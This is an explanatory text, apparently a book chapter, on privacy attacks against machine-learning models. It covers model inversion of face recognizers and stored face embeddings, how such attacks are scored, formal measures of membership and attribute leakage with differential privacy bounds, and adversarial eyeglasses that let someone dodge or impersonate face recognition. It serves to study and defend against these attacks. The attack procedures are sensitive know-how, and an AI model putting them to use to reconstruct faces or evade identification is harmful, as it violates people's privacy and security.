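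The 95 percent figure needs the most caution. The researchers defined skilled workers as those who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75 percent of them right, so they chose the group by its score on the test. If every worker did five tasks and had an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, those who happened to get four or five right would average 89 percent, purely through selection. Some workers may really have been better at matching faces, but the figure doesn't show how much better.

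The line-up was also fairly easy because the researchers chose the other faces at random from the database, not for their likeness to the target. A rough resemblance could be enough to identify the right person.

### Attacking through queries

MI-Face, as described, needs white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the scores, one pixel at a time. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on their own models, not on the commercial face-recognition services they mention. For softmax regression, the black-box attack took about a minute, and the pictures looked identical to those from the white-box attack.

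The researchers only estimated the time for the larger models. Each step needs two queries per pixel, or about 20,600 queries, which takes 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds per query. The perceptron's 3,096 steps would take about 52 days and the autoencoder's 4,729 steps about 79 days, which matches the paper's range of 50 to 80 days. The perceptron attack would also need about 64 million queries, and most prediction services charged by the query.

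The researchers proposed rounding the confidence scores as a simple defence for black-box models. Suppose brightening one pixel raises a score from 0.02513 to 0.02514. If the service rounds to the nearest 0.01, it returns 0.03 both times and the attacker learns nothing about that pixel. In tests on softmax regression, rounding to the nearest 0.05 left no recognizable face, and with rounding to the nearest 0.1 the attack produced no picture. Rounding doesn't protect against an attacker who has the model's parameters.

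The abstract concludes that a service can avoid such attacks with "negligible degradation to utility", but the paper acknowledges that the team had not tested whether an attacker could adapt to the defence. One obvious adaptation is to change many pixels at once, so that the score moves by more than the rounding unit. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes a later attack by Mostafa Kahla and colleagues that uses only the predicted name, without the scores. It makes small changes to a picture, records when the name changes, and estimates from this which way to adjust the picture. Rounding is also weak against membership inference. When Shokri, Stronati and colleagues rounded a shopping model's scores to one decimal place in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), their attack's accuracy fell only from 92 to 89 percent.

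### An average or a photograph

Shokri's team also argued that MI-Face recovers an average of the features the model associates with a class, not any particular training image. The picture looks like a person only because each class in a face recognizer is one person. To show this, they ran the attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. None of the ten resulting pictures showed a recognizable object. The best, for trucks, vaguely resembled all the truck photographs blended together.

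*Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018) repeats the attack on the AT&T photographs and describes its goal as recovering the average of all samples with one label. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that this should not be called a breach of the training data's privacy, except in extreme cases where the training examples are the only members of the class. The AT&T data come fairly close to that exception, since the model learned each person from seven similar photographs, whose average looks much like any one of them.

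The Mechanical Turk study cannot settle the matter, because it tested only likeness. Workers matched the reconstruction to a test-set photograph of the target, which the model had never received. A recognizable likeness is still a loss of privacy for someone who gave photographs to a private system. But the result is weak evidence about models whose classes contain many people. If the class is a disease, its average is a typical case, which textbooks already describe.

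### Adding an image generator

MI-Face on its own was almost useless against larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three deep face recognizers trained on 30,000 pictures of 1,000 celebrities. The recognizers accepted the resulting pictures as the target, but the pictures were adversarial examples that looked like meaningless patterns to the eye. One co-author, Dawn Song, had worked on the *Paragraph* attacks at Carnegie Mellon and was by then at Berkeley.

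Zhang and colleagues solved this by letting the attacker search only among realistic faces. They first trained a generative adversarial network on public photographs of other people. Such a system has two parts, a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture and a discriminator that scores how real the picture looks. The attacker then adjusts the list of numbers, called z, to minimise

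−D(G(z)) − 100 × log C(G(z))

where G(z) is the generated face, D is the discriminator's realism score and C is the recognizer's confidence in the target's name. The attack starts from five random lists, improves each for 1,500 steps and keeps the best.

The researchers trained a separate classifier on the same 1,000 people and counted an attack as successful if this classifier also identified the reconstructed face as the target. MI-Face scored 0 percent on all three recognizers. The new attack scored 28, 44 and 46 percent, and the target was among the classifier's top five matches 53, 72 and 76 percent of the time. A generator used without the recognizer scored 0 percent, so the new attack did extract information about the person from the recognizer.

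The models that recognized faces better were now more vulnerable to the attack, the reverse of the 2015 pattern. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model recognizes people well by learning a strong link between faces and names, and the attacker exploits that link. On this view, the blurry pictures from the 2015 perceptron and autoencoder resulted from a weak search and did not show that those models kept faces private.

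The generator also helps an attacker who has a damaged photograph. The 2015 paper outlined an attack on blurred faces, using AuxTerm, but left the experiments to a technical report. With a blurred photograph to start from, the new attack succeeded 43 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the generator without the recognizer. When only the centre of the face was hidden, the attack succeeded 78 to 82 percent of the time. The generator alone succeeded 34 percent of the time in that case, because the rest of the photograph reveals a lot about the person.

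Later attacks used better generators. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, aimed for pictures that were varied as well as accurate, and tested their method on faces and chest X-rays. A person's training photographs differ, so an attack that produces the same likeness a hundred times has not recovered them. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*, give an example with five training photographs, in which an attack that reproduces all five can have the same average accuracy as one that reproduces a single photograph repeatedly.

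Their own measure assigns each reconstruction to the closest training photograph, then checks which photographs have no reconstruction assigned to them. Many had none, even under a 2022 attack by Lukas Struppek and colleagues that Li's team regarded as the most advanced. The test is lenient, because a photograph counts as matched if it is the closest one to a reconstruction, however poor the likeness. Ten years after MI-Face, Shokri's distinction between a person's general appearance and a particular photograph therefore still held for attacks on classifiers.

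### Attacks on stored face codes

Many newer face recognizers convert each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, instead of choosing from a fixed list of names. They treat two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are similar enough. An operator can then add a new person by storing one embedding, without retraining the model. Companies often regarded embeddings as safe to store because they are not pictures.

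Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, reconstruct faces from these embeddings. Their generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. They call the attack training-free because one ready-made generator works against any recognizer. The attack proceeds in three stages:

1. Prepare 1,000 patterns of noise that produce proper faces. The attacker does this once and reuses them.
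2. Find the three patterns whose faces have embeddings closest to the stolen one.
3. Adjust these patterns, starting with the best, until the similarity passes a high threshold, and then stop. Further adjustment would only fit the quirks of one recognizer.

The person does not have to have been in the recognizer's training data, so this attack exposes the operator's stored records and is not evidence that the model memorized its training photographs.

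The researchers attacked four recognizers, two of which had special protection against inversion. They tested the reconstructions from those two on all four recognizers, and on average the reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person 84 to 93 percent of the time. These averages include the recognizer under attack, which is the easiest to fool. For PartialFace, one of the protected systems, excluding the attacked system lowered the average on one dataset from 84 to 80 percent.

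Ten people also judged reconstructions from PartialFace. They chose the right person from three candidates about 81 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This line-up was harder than the one in 2015 because the researchers used similar-looking people as the wrong answers. On the simpler question of whether the reconstruction and the target were the same person, the participants were right 71.5 percent of the time.

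Human evaluation scores were lower in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), which inverts models that take both pictures and text. In its user studies, with 4,240 participants for one face dataset and 8,000 for another, people recognized the right identity in 53 to 61 percent of reconstructions. That range also includes the result of a smaller study of dog pictures.

### Which reconstructions count as successes

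Studies with human judges are expensive, so most researchers kept the scoring method of Zhang and colleagues, in which a second classifier trained on the same people identifies the face. Zhang's team chose a different network because a reconstruction might contain meaningless patterns that fit only the attacked model. This precaution fails if the patterns also fool the second network. Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were built against, which researchers call transfer.

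Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested how often this happens. They gave the second classifier reconstructions that did not look like the target, and in one setup it still labeled 89 percent of them as the target. As a control, they assigned random names to photographs of strangers, and the classifier's label matched the assigned name less than 1 percent of the time. The failed reconstructions evidently contained patterns that both networks classified as the target's face.

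The team then rescored 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset with Google's Gemini 2.0, a general model that can compare pictures. They gave Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. On real photographs, Gemini correctly classified 94 percent of matching pairs and 96 percent of non-matching pairs. The table gives four of the 27 results. The false-positive rate is the percentage of the reconstructions rejected by Gemini that the classifier had accepted.

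| Attack and source of the generator's training pictures | Success by classifier | Success by Gemini | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, photographs from Flickr | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| IF-GMI, artistic portraits | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI, celebrity photographs | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |
| KEDMI, photographs from Flickr | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The first row shows the 2022 attack by Struppek and colleagues, in which 28 of every 100 reconstructions resembled the target. The classifier accepted about 27 of these, but it also accepted 65 of the 72 that did not, so about seven in ten of the reconstructions it accepted were false successes. The false-positive rate ranged from 41 to 99 percent across the 23 setups without a defence against inversion, and from 15 to 41 percent across the four with one. When Gemini was used to judge the results, no attack succeeded more than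 80 percent of the time.

These rates depend on Gemini's judgments, so Ho and colleagues checked those judgments against people's. Four participants judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the team kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Of the reconstructions that people rejected, the classifier accepted 44 percent and Gemini 15 percent, though another table in the paper puts Gemini's figure at 23 percent. Gemini is clearly the better judge. But the classifier's 44 percent is well below most of the rates the team measured with Gemini as the reference, so the measured size of the problem depends on whether people or Gemini are the reference.

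Inversion remains a danger under the stricter evaluation. Gemini accepted 73 percent of the pictures from Kahla's attack. That attack needs only the predicted name, so rounding the recognition model's confidence scores, or even hiding them, would not have stopped it.

In October 2026, Smith, Torp and Breuer argued in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the usual tests understate the danger. Researchers who propose a defence often test it against a standard attack with its published settings, even when the defence interferes with those settings. Smith's team made two small changes to the attack, replacing the formula it minimises and making its initial steps ten times larger. The attack's success rate on one dataset rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. It went from 10.5 to 69.2 percent against one defence, and from 82.3 to 96.9 percent against a model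 with no defence. Fredrikson's team had not tested rounding in this way in 2015.

The results here also depended on which classifier scored the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues evaluated the same pictures with the usual classifier and with one trained to resist adversarial examples. When the target model had also been trained this way, the usual classifier recognized 43 percent of the reconstructions and the resistant one recognized 90 percent.

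Both criticisms can be right, since one concerns the strength of the attacks and the other concerns how their results are scored. Smith's team still counted successes using classifiers trained to identify the same people, a method that Ho's team found unreliable. The resistant classifier should be harder to fool with meaningless patterns, but its scores alone cannot show how many of the additional successes a person would recognize.

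## Mathematical definitions of what a model leaks

An attack on a model can succeed because the model retained information specific to one person's record, or because it learned a general pattern that also fits that person. The warfarin attack relied mostly on a general pattern, the effect of the VKORC1 gene on the dose. Some researchers objected that inferring a gene in this way is ordinary science and not a breach of privacy. Starting in 2016, Fredrikson, Jha and others at Carnegie Mellon and Wisconsin tried to define leakage mathematically, and the warfarin attack scores very differently under their two main definitions.

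### Facts about everyone

Suppose a study finds that smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, and an insurer then raises premiums by the same amount for Farid and Gita, two people it knows are smokers. Gita took part in the study and Farid did not, but the study would have reached the same result without Gita.

If a breach means that outsiders can infer more about a person after a release than before it, this study breached the privacy of every smoker. Shokri and colleagues raise this problem with model inversion, arguing that the maker of an accurate model cannot prevent such inferences because the correlations hold for the whole population, whoever is in the training sample. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, addressed the issue in a June 2016 essay, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, which OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists as a response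 to inference attacks on machine learning. McSherry treats a fact as private if you could have kept it secret by withholding your own data, which Farid could not have done.

Statisticians who work on census data have the same concern. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that a before-and-after comparison would count even learning that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation. Experts on privacy and cryptography titled their reply to a working paper about the 2020 US census, which they criticized, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021).

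The argument for calling it a breach is based on harm, since Farid pays more whether or not the insurer's knowledge came from Farid's record. A post on the BMJ blog site uses the term "stigmatizing analytics" for inferences that hurt a group, such as a finding that people near an industrial site have high cancer rates, which could make them less employable. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that accurate inferences from other people's records can disclose private information about an individual, which differential privacy assumes is not a violation.

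Much of the disagreement arises because patients and hospitals face different decisions, which need different measures. A patient deciding whether to give a hospital their record needs to know what extra risk the record creates. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model needs to know everything outsiders could infer with it, including facts about people who never visited the hospital.

### With and without the model

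In *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* (2016), Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues consider an organisation that wants to release a model it has used internally. They adapt a method from cryptography that compares attackers in two hypothetical situations. In the first, the attacker receives some facts about a randomly chosen person in the training data, can query the model, and guesses a hidden value. In the second, an attacker has the same task but no model. The advantage is the difference between their chances of guessing correctly.

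In the warfarin case, both attackers know how common each value is and everything in the patient's record except the dose and the VKORC1 gene. The attacker with the model also knows the dose. If the success rates are 58 percent with the model and 36 percent without it, the advantage is 22 percentage points. The advantage would be smaller if the attacker without the model also knew which variants are common in which ethnic groups.

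The game uses people from the training data, but a random training sample resembles the population, so the result mostly measures how strong the correlation is in the population. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that another organisation could collect similar data and build a model that allows the same inferences. They leave it to context whether an advantage of 1/N counts as an attack, where N is the number of people in the training data. Such an advantage could mean that the model exposes one person completely.

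They then ask what makes a function easy to invert. For a model with yes-or-no inputs and output, this depends on influence, the probability that flipping the hidden input changes the output when the other inputs are random. Suppose a model outputs "yes" only if all three of its inputs are "yes". The hidden input matters only when the other two are both "yes", so its influence is 1/4. An attacker who knows the output and the other inputs can identify the hidden input with certainty in that quarter of cases and has a 50 percent chance of guessing it in the rest, for an overall accuracy of 62.5 percent. If the model instead outputs whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd, every input has influence 1 and the attacker can always identify the hidden one.

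A little noise can reverse this. With 21 inputs, an attacker who knows the other 20 perfectly can always recover the hidden one from the odd-or-even model. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about each of those 20, accuracy falls to 50.6 percent, because an odd number of errors is almost as likely as an even number. Wu and colleagues call this loss "invertibility interference". The noise would not affect an attacker facing a model that copies the hidden input to its output.

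### Inside and outside the training data

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measure the risk of contributing a record. Fredrikson and Jha are also among the authors. Their membership game has four steps:

1. Draw n records at random from the population and train a model on them.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, pick a record from the training data. On tails, draw a new one from the population.
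3. Give the attacker the record, access to the model, the number n and full knowledge of the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record is a member of the training data or an outsider.

Membership advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Members and outsiders come from the same population, so any advantage must come through the model, not from the record alone.

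In the attribute game, the attacker sees part of the record and guesses the rest. Attribute advantage is the attacker's success rate on members minus the success rate on outsiders. By this measure, the VKORC1 attack has an advantage of at most about 4 points instead of 22, and the insurer in the smoking example has almost none. Yeom and colleagues prefer this measure because, if they compared the attacker with one who lacks the model, measured leakage would rise whenever the model became more accurate, even if it exposed members and outsiders equally. An attacker can score well on their measure by deliberately guessing wrong about outsiders, but they accept this because the trick works only if the attacker can tell who is a member.

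An attacker with an attribute advantage can turn it into an equal membership advantage by guessing the hidden field and calling the record a member if the guess matches the true value. To convert in the other direction, when the hidden field has m possible values, the attacker can pick one at random, put it in the record and run a membership attack, but this keeps only 1/m of the membership advantage.

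Trying every value works better in practice. On the warfarin data, when the model overfitted, it inferred patients' genes more effectively than the 2014 attack did. But on Netflix film ratings, none of the attacks could reliably determine whether a user had rated a given film.

### How an accuracy gap becomes an advantage

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting always gives an attacker some membership advantage. To attack a classifier, the attacker submits the record once, guesses "member" if the model gives the correct label, and guesses "outsider" if it doesn't. The attacker's advantage equals the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data.

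**Proof.** Let H be the probability that the attacker guesses "member" for a member, and F the probability of the same guess for an outsider. The coin makes each case equally likely, so the attacker is right with probability ½H + ½(1 − F). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives an advantage of H − F. The attacker guesses "member" exactly when the model is correct, so H is the accuracy on training data and F is the accuracy on new data. The advantage is therefore the gap between them. ∎

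The same argument works for any error measure that ranges from 0 to a maximum B. The attacker guesses "outsider" with probability equal to the error divided by B, and the attacker's advantage is the gap in average error divided by B.

In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained a network on a public set of German credit records. It labeled 93.7 percent of its training records and 70.1 percent of new ones correctly, so the theorem gives an advantage of 0.236. If an attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, the model labels 937 of the members and 701 of the outsiders correctly. The attacker guesses that a record is a member whenever the model labels it correctly, and so is right about 937 members and 299 outsiders. That is 61.8 percent of all 2,000 records, the same accuracy that Leino and Fredrikson measured for this attack.

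The attack is much less useful for identifying individual members. Of the 1,638 records that the attacker calls members, 57 percent are members. The coin toss in the game also makes half of the candidates members, a share few real attackers could expect. If only 100 of 1,000 candidates were members, the attacker would name about 94 members and 631 nonmembers, so only 13 percent of the records it named would be members.

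Yeom and colleagues also tried a one-query attack on image classifiers that requires knowing only the model's average error during training. Shokri's earlier method trains many copies of the target, called "shadow models", on data the attacker knows, to learn how a model's outputs differ between examples it was trained on and examples it wasn't. On CIFAR-10, precision was 69 percent for the one-query attack and 72 to 74 percent for Shokri's. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 87 percent for the one-query attack and over 99 percent for Shokri's.

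An attacker's advantage in guessing an attribute depends on the attribute's influence on the prediction as well as on overfitting. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants and changes the predicted dose by 10 mg. The attacker chooses the variant whose prediction is closer to the real dose, which is correct unless the model's error exceeds 5 mg in the wrong direction. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg for members and 10 mg for outsiders, the attacker is right about 73 percent of members and 69 percent of outsiders, so the advantage is 4 points. The advantage would be close to zero if the gene had no effect on the dose, because the attacker would be guessing blindly in both groups, or if it changed the dose by 100 mg, because the attacker would almost always be right in both.

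### The limit from differential privacy

If a training procedure satisfies differential privacy with budget ε, an attacker's membership advantage is at most e^ε − 1. By the definition of differential privacy, replacing one person's record with a stranger's and retraining the model changes the probability of any outcome, including the guess "member", by a factor of at most e^ε. So the probability H of guessing "member" for someone in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability F of guessing it for someone outside the data. The advantage, H − F, is therefore at most (e^ε − 1) × F, which cannot exceed e^ε − 1 because F is at most 1.

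With ε = 0.25, the limit on the advantage is 0.28, so the attacker can be right at most 64 percent of the time. The limit reaches 1 at about ε = 0.69, and the theorem gives no guarantee beyond that. Applying the definition to the guess "outsider" as well gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is 0.12 at ε = 0.25 and 0.46 at ε = 1, but 0.99 at ε = 5. The warfarin models that kept simulated patients safe in 2014 needed ε = 20, so neither formula guaranteed those patients any real privacy protection.

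The limit holds even if an attacker already knows a lot about a person. It does not prevent inferences from general patterns, so the insurer in the smoking example could draw the same conclusion from a study that used differential privacy.

### Leaks without overfitting

A model with a small accuracy gap can still leak which records it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues demonstrate this with a malicious training program. For each training record, the program uses a secret key to compute a meaningless input and a fake label, and adds the pair to the training data. An attacker with the key can later compute the same pair for anyone's record and send the input to the model. If the model returns the fake label, the record was probably in the training data. With ten classes, the label for a record outside the training data would match by chance one time in ten, so the researchers used three keys,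 which reduces the chance of a false match to one in a thousand.

They tested the method on three sets of images. The rigged networks were between 1.4 and 4.7 percentage points less accurate than normal ones. Once the networks were large enough, the attacker's advantage was above 0.9 on all three sets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the gap between training and test accuracy was under 2 points. The experiment shows that a model can reveal which examples it was trained on without overfitting. This is a real danger for anyone who trains on private data with someone else's software, but the experiment does not show that honestly trained models leak in this way.

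### Evidence in the weights

Leino and Fredrikson, both at Carnegie Mellon, looked for such leaks in honestly trained models. They gave the attacker white-box access and argued that memorization can affect how a model reaches an answer even when the answer is correct. In their example, a face recognizer's training data included a photograph of Tony Blair against an unusual pink background. The network relied mostly on the face in new photographs of Blair but on the pink background in the training photograph. An attacker who can inspect the network can treat this reliance on the background as a sign that the photograph was in the training data.

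To find these quirks, the attacker trains a second model, called a proxy, in the same way on different records from the same population. For a simple model that adds up weighted features, the attacker subtracts the proxy's weights from the target's. Suppose the target gives sunglasses a weight of 0.8 as a sign of one celebrity, and the proxy gives them 0.1. The difference of 0.7 suggests that the target's training data had unusually many pictures of that celebrity in sunglasses, so such a picture is more likely to be a member. The attack adds up this evidence over all features and converts the total into a probability of membership. Leino and Fredrikson prove that no attack does better if the features are independent, follow bell curves with equal spread in the training data and the population, and the attacker knows their averages in both.

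Deep networks are harder because a feature inside one network rarely corresponds to the feature in the same place in another. So the researchers keep the target's lower layers and train a proxy only for the layers above them. They approximate both sets of upper layers with a weighted sum around each record and compare the weights. They repeat this at every layer, and a small additional network combines the results. In a variant, another network learns to compare the weights instead of subtracting them.

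They tested the attacks on nine real datasets, training the target on a quarter of the records and giving the attacker a separate half. The table shows six of them. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Gap between training and test accuracy | One-query attack | Shadow models | White-box, subtraction | White-box, learned comparison |
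|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| Adult (census records) | 1.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 16.4 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| German Credit | 23.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 87.2 |

The accuracy gap accounts for most of each result, and inspecting the weights usually adds only a few points. This helps most on MNIST, where attacks that use only the model's outputs barely beat guessing.

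Leino and Fredrikson put more weight on precision, because an attacker who can confidently identify even one member has breached that person's privacy. They raised the precision of the learned comparison above 75 percent on all the image networks, including the MNIST one, by accepting only high scores. With shadow models, a stricter threshold sometimes lowered precision. But their strictest setting is meant to mistake only about 1 percent of outsiders for members, and if it did, an attack with 75 percent precision would find only about 3 percent of members.

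The MNIST figures for the learned comparison are also inconsistent. Before any threshold change, the reported recall of 42.1 percent and accuracy of 52.1 percent imply a precision of about 53 percent, but the paper's table gives 64 percent. The researchers averaged ten runs, and a few runs with very few accusations could explain the difference. The MNIST result for subtraction doesn't have this problem.

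Experiments on artificial data give the clearest evidence that honest training can leak without an accuracy gap. One model, trained on only 100 records, classified every training record and every new record correctly, yet the subtraction attack reached 60 percent accuracy. The data met the assumptions of the proof. With 400 training records, the attack's accuracy fell to 55 percent. The model's confidence scores may have differed between members and outsiders, so the experiment shows only that equal accuracy is not enough to protect members.

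Leino and Fredrikson then tested models trained with a slightly relaxed version of differential privacy. On the face data at ε = 0.25, their attack was right 53.5 percent of the time, an advantage of 0.07. That is a quarter of the limit proved by Yeom's team and over half of the tighter limit. At ε = 16, some private models leaked about as much as unprotected ones. But the private models were often nearly useless. The face recognizer's accuracy on new photographs fell from 84 to 46 percent at ε = 16, and the CIFAR-10 models did no better than random guessing at any ε. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much an accurate private model would leak. The researchers suggest training first on public data and then using the private records only for the final layers, as Martín Abadi and colleagues had already tried.

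### Where the assumptions break down

The theorems assume that training records are drawn independently from one population. Real records may not be independent. Relatives share genes, and one person may contribute several photographs, so a record outside the training data can closely resemble one inside it. The attribute formula also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. When Yeom and colleagues checked this on real data, errors on training records clustered more tightly around zero. An attacker who knew only the training error did much better than the formula predicted.

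Another difficulty is that membership advantage is an average over all records, so a model that fully exposes 1 person in 1,000 and nobody else can have an advantage of 0.001. The average also does not show who those people are, though they have the most reason to withhold their data.

Recent face-reconstruction experiments test the definitions more than the theorems, because they measure likeness and do not compare members of the training data with outsiders. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that many training photographs had no matching reconstruction, which supports the distinction between learning what a person looks like and recovering a particular record. The 2025 DiffMI attack on stored face codes is harder to reconcile with the definition based on training data, because its victims need not be in that data. Under Yeom's definition, an attack that works equally well on members and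 outsiders has an advantage of zero, even if it shows someone's face clearly.

In his 2016 talk *Machine Learning and Privacy*, Shmatikov, one of Shokri's co-authors, called overfitting "the common enemy" of privacy and accuracy. That is true for membership inference through a model's outputs, where better generalization helps both. But the claim fails for face recognizers, since Zhang's team found in 2019 that more accurate ones were easier to invert.

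## Simulated attacks on face recognition and a commercial service

Model inversion starts from a blank image and searches for a picture that a recognizer strongly links to a name. The eyeglass attack in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) uses the same kind of search, but it starts from a photograph of the attacker, changes only part of it, and tries to make the recognizer give the wrong name. Sharif and colleagues tested the attack by editing photographs and giving them to the model before anyone wore printed glasses.

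The main simulations keep the paper's threat model, in which the attacker has white-box access to an already trained recognizer, but they also let the attacker set each edited pixel to an exact value. Sharif (2019), in *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, later argued that attacks that depend on this ability are often impractical. The team ran the simulations first because an attacker who failed with this much control would probably also fail with real glasses.

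### Dodging and impersonation as search problems

The recognizer computes a raw score s for each name. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The loss for a name c is the negative logarithm of its probability:

loss(c) = −log( e^s(c) ÷ sum of e^s over all names )

The loss is near 0 when the model gives the name a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The formula printed in 2016 takes the probabilities as its input, not the raw scores. Read literally, it would apply softmax twice and, with three names, keep the loss between 0.55 and 1.55. The version above is the standard one and presumably the one the researchers ran.

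Let x be the attacker's photograph and r the change to it. For impersonation, the attacker looks for the r that minimises the loss for the target's name on the edited picture x + r. For dodging, the attacker looks for the r that maximises the loss for their own name. Neither objective includes Szegedy's penalty on the size of r. The glasses are in plain view, so their colours can change a lot as long as they still pass for glasses.

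Suppose a recognizer can identify only Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Ana is the attacker. The table shows invented scores for her photograph and two edited versions of it.

| Picture | Raw scores (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Probabilities | Loss for Ana | Loss for Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5, 3, 1 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| Glasses for dodging | 3, 4, 1 | 25.9%, 70.5%, 3.5% | 1.35 | 3.35 |
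| Glasses for impersonating Chloe | 2, 2, 5 | 4.5%, 4.5%, 90.9% | 3.09 | 0.09 |

With the dodging glasses, the recognizer outputs "Ben". Ana has avoided recognition, but someone who needed to pass for Chloe would have failed.

The gradients at the unedited picture show why dodging is easier than impersonation. The dodging objective pushes Ana's score down with a strength of 0.133 (1 minus her probability), Ben's up with 0.117 and Chloe's up with 0.016, so the search moves mainly towards Ben, the nearest alternative. The impersonation objective has to lift Chloe, the least likely name, above both of the others. It pushes her score up with a strength of 0.984, Ana's down with 0.867 and Ben's down with 0.117.

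The program works backwards through the network to calculate which colour changes would move its output in the desired direction. It starts with eyeglass frames in a single colour, such as yellow, pastes them onto the photograph and adjusts their colours by gradient descent for at most 300 steps, since further steps gained little. At each step it also moves the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, so that the pattern does not depend on exact placement. With about 30 photographs of the attacker, one step took 53 seconds on a MacBook Pro, so a full run could take about 4.4 hours.

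### Three recognizers and eight experiments

The largest recognizer was a 39-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues at Oxford had trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. It scored 98.95 percent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark for judging whether two photographs show the same person. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also needed to recognize people in their laboratory, so they trained two more recognizers. One could identify ten people, who were the first three authors, two colleagues and five celebrities. The other could identify 143, the same three authors and 140 celebrities. On photographs not used in training, they named the right person 97.43 and 96.75 percent of the time, respectively.

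The researchers had only about 40 photographs per person, too few to train a large network from scratch, so they used a standard shortcut called transfer learning. They kept the first 37 layers of the Oxford network, which turn a face into a list of features, and trained only a new final stage that matches features to names. Because the three recognizers shared layers, an attack that exploits a weakness in those layers could work on all three.

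The team picked 20 enrolled people at random to play the attacker for the 2,622-person and 143-person models, and used all ten people for the small model. Each attack ran on three photographs of the attacker, and the researchers chose impersonation targets at random. Dodging succeeded if the model's most probable name was wrong, and impersonation succeeded if that name was the target's.

| Experiment | Area changed | Goal | People the model knows | Success rate |
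|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole face | Dodging | 2,622 | 100% |
| 2 | Whole face | Impersonation | 2,622 | 100% |
| 3 | Frames only | Dodging | 2,622 | 100% |
| 4 | Frames only | Dodging | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | Frames only | Dodging | 143 | 100% |
| 6 | Frames only | Impersonation | 2,622 | 91.67% |
| 7 | Frames only | Impersonation | 10 | 100% |
| 8 | Frames only | Impersonation | 143 | 100% |

The changes to the whole face were probably invisible to people. They averaged 1.7 units per pixel, while the error from printing and scanning a picture averaged 22.9 units, more than 13 times as much. Printing errors would hide changes that small, and nobody can repaint a face that precisely, so Sharif and colleagues regarded the first two experiments as far from practical and confined the other six to the frames.

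The frames cover about 6.5 percent of the picture. The models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the attacker controls roughly 3,300 pixels, or nearly 10,000 red, green and blue values. This area is small, but it lies across the eyes and gives the search many values to adjust.

The one result below 100 percent came from 60 attempts, of which 55 must have succeeded. Since each attacker kept the same target for all three photographs, the five failures involved at least two of the 20 attacker-target pairs. Sharif and colleagues hypothesized, but did not test, that when a model can recognize thousands of people, the images it assigns to other people lie between the attacker and some targets, so the search has to cross several boundaries instead of one.

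Later results fit the hypothesis. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, reran the 2016 attack on two new recognizers built on the Oxford network and two built on OpenFace, a much smaller network with a different design. They used a stricter test, in which dodging had to push the probability of the correct name below 1 percent and impersonation had to push the target's above 92 percent. Dodging still succeeded every time. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two ten-person models, 98 percent of the time on the 143-person Oxford model, and 88 percent of the time on the 143-person OpenFace model. The success on OpenFace also shows that the 2016 result was not specific to one network.

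The same comparison shows how much the attack depends on bold colours. The team tried a well-known method that limits how much any pixel may change, here to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When confined to the frames, this method dodged recognition only 37 to 85 percent of the time and impersonated the target 3 to 13 percent of the time. The glasses work because the attacker can change a few pixels a lot, while Szegedy's examples make slight changes to many pixels.

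### From edited pictures to real glasses

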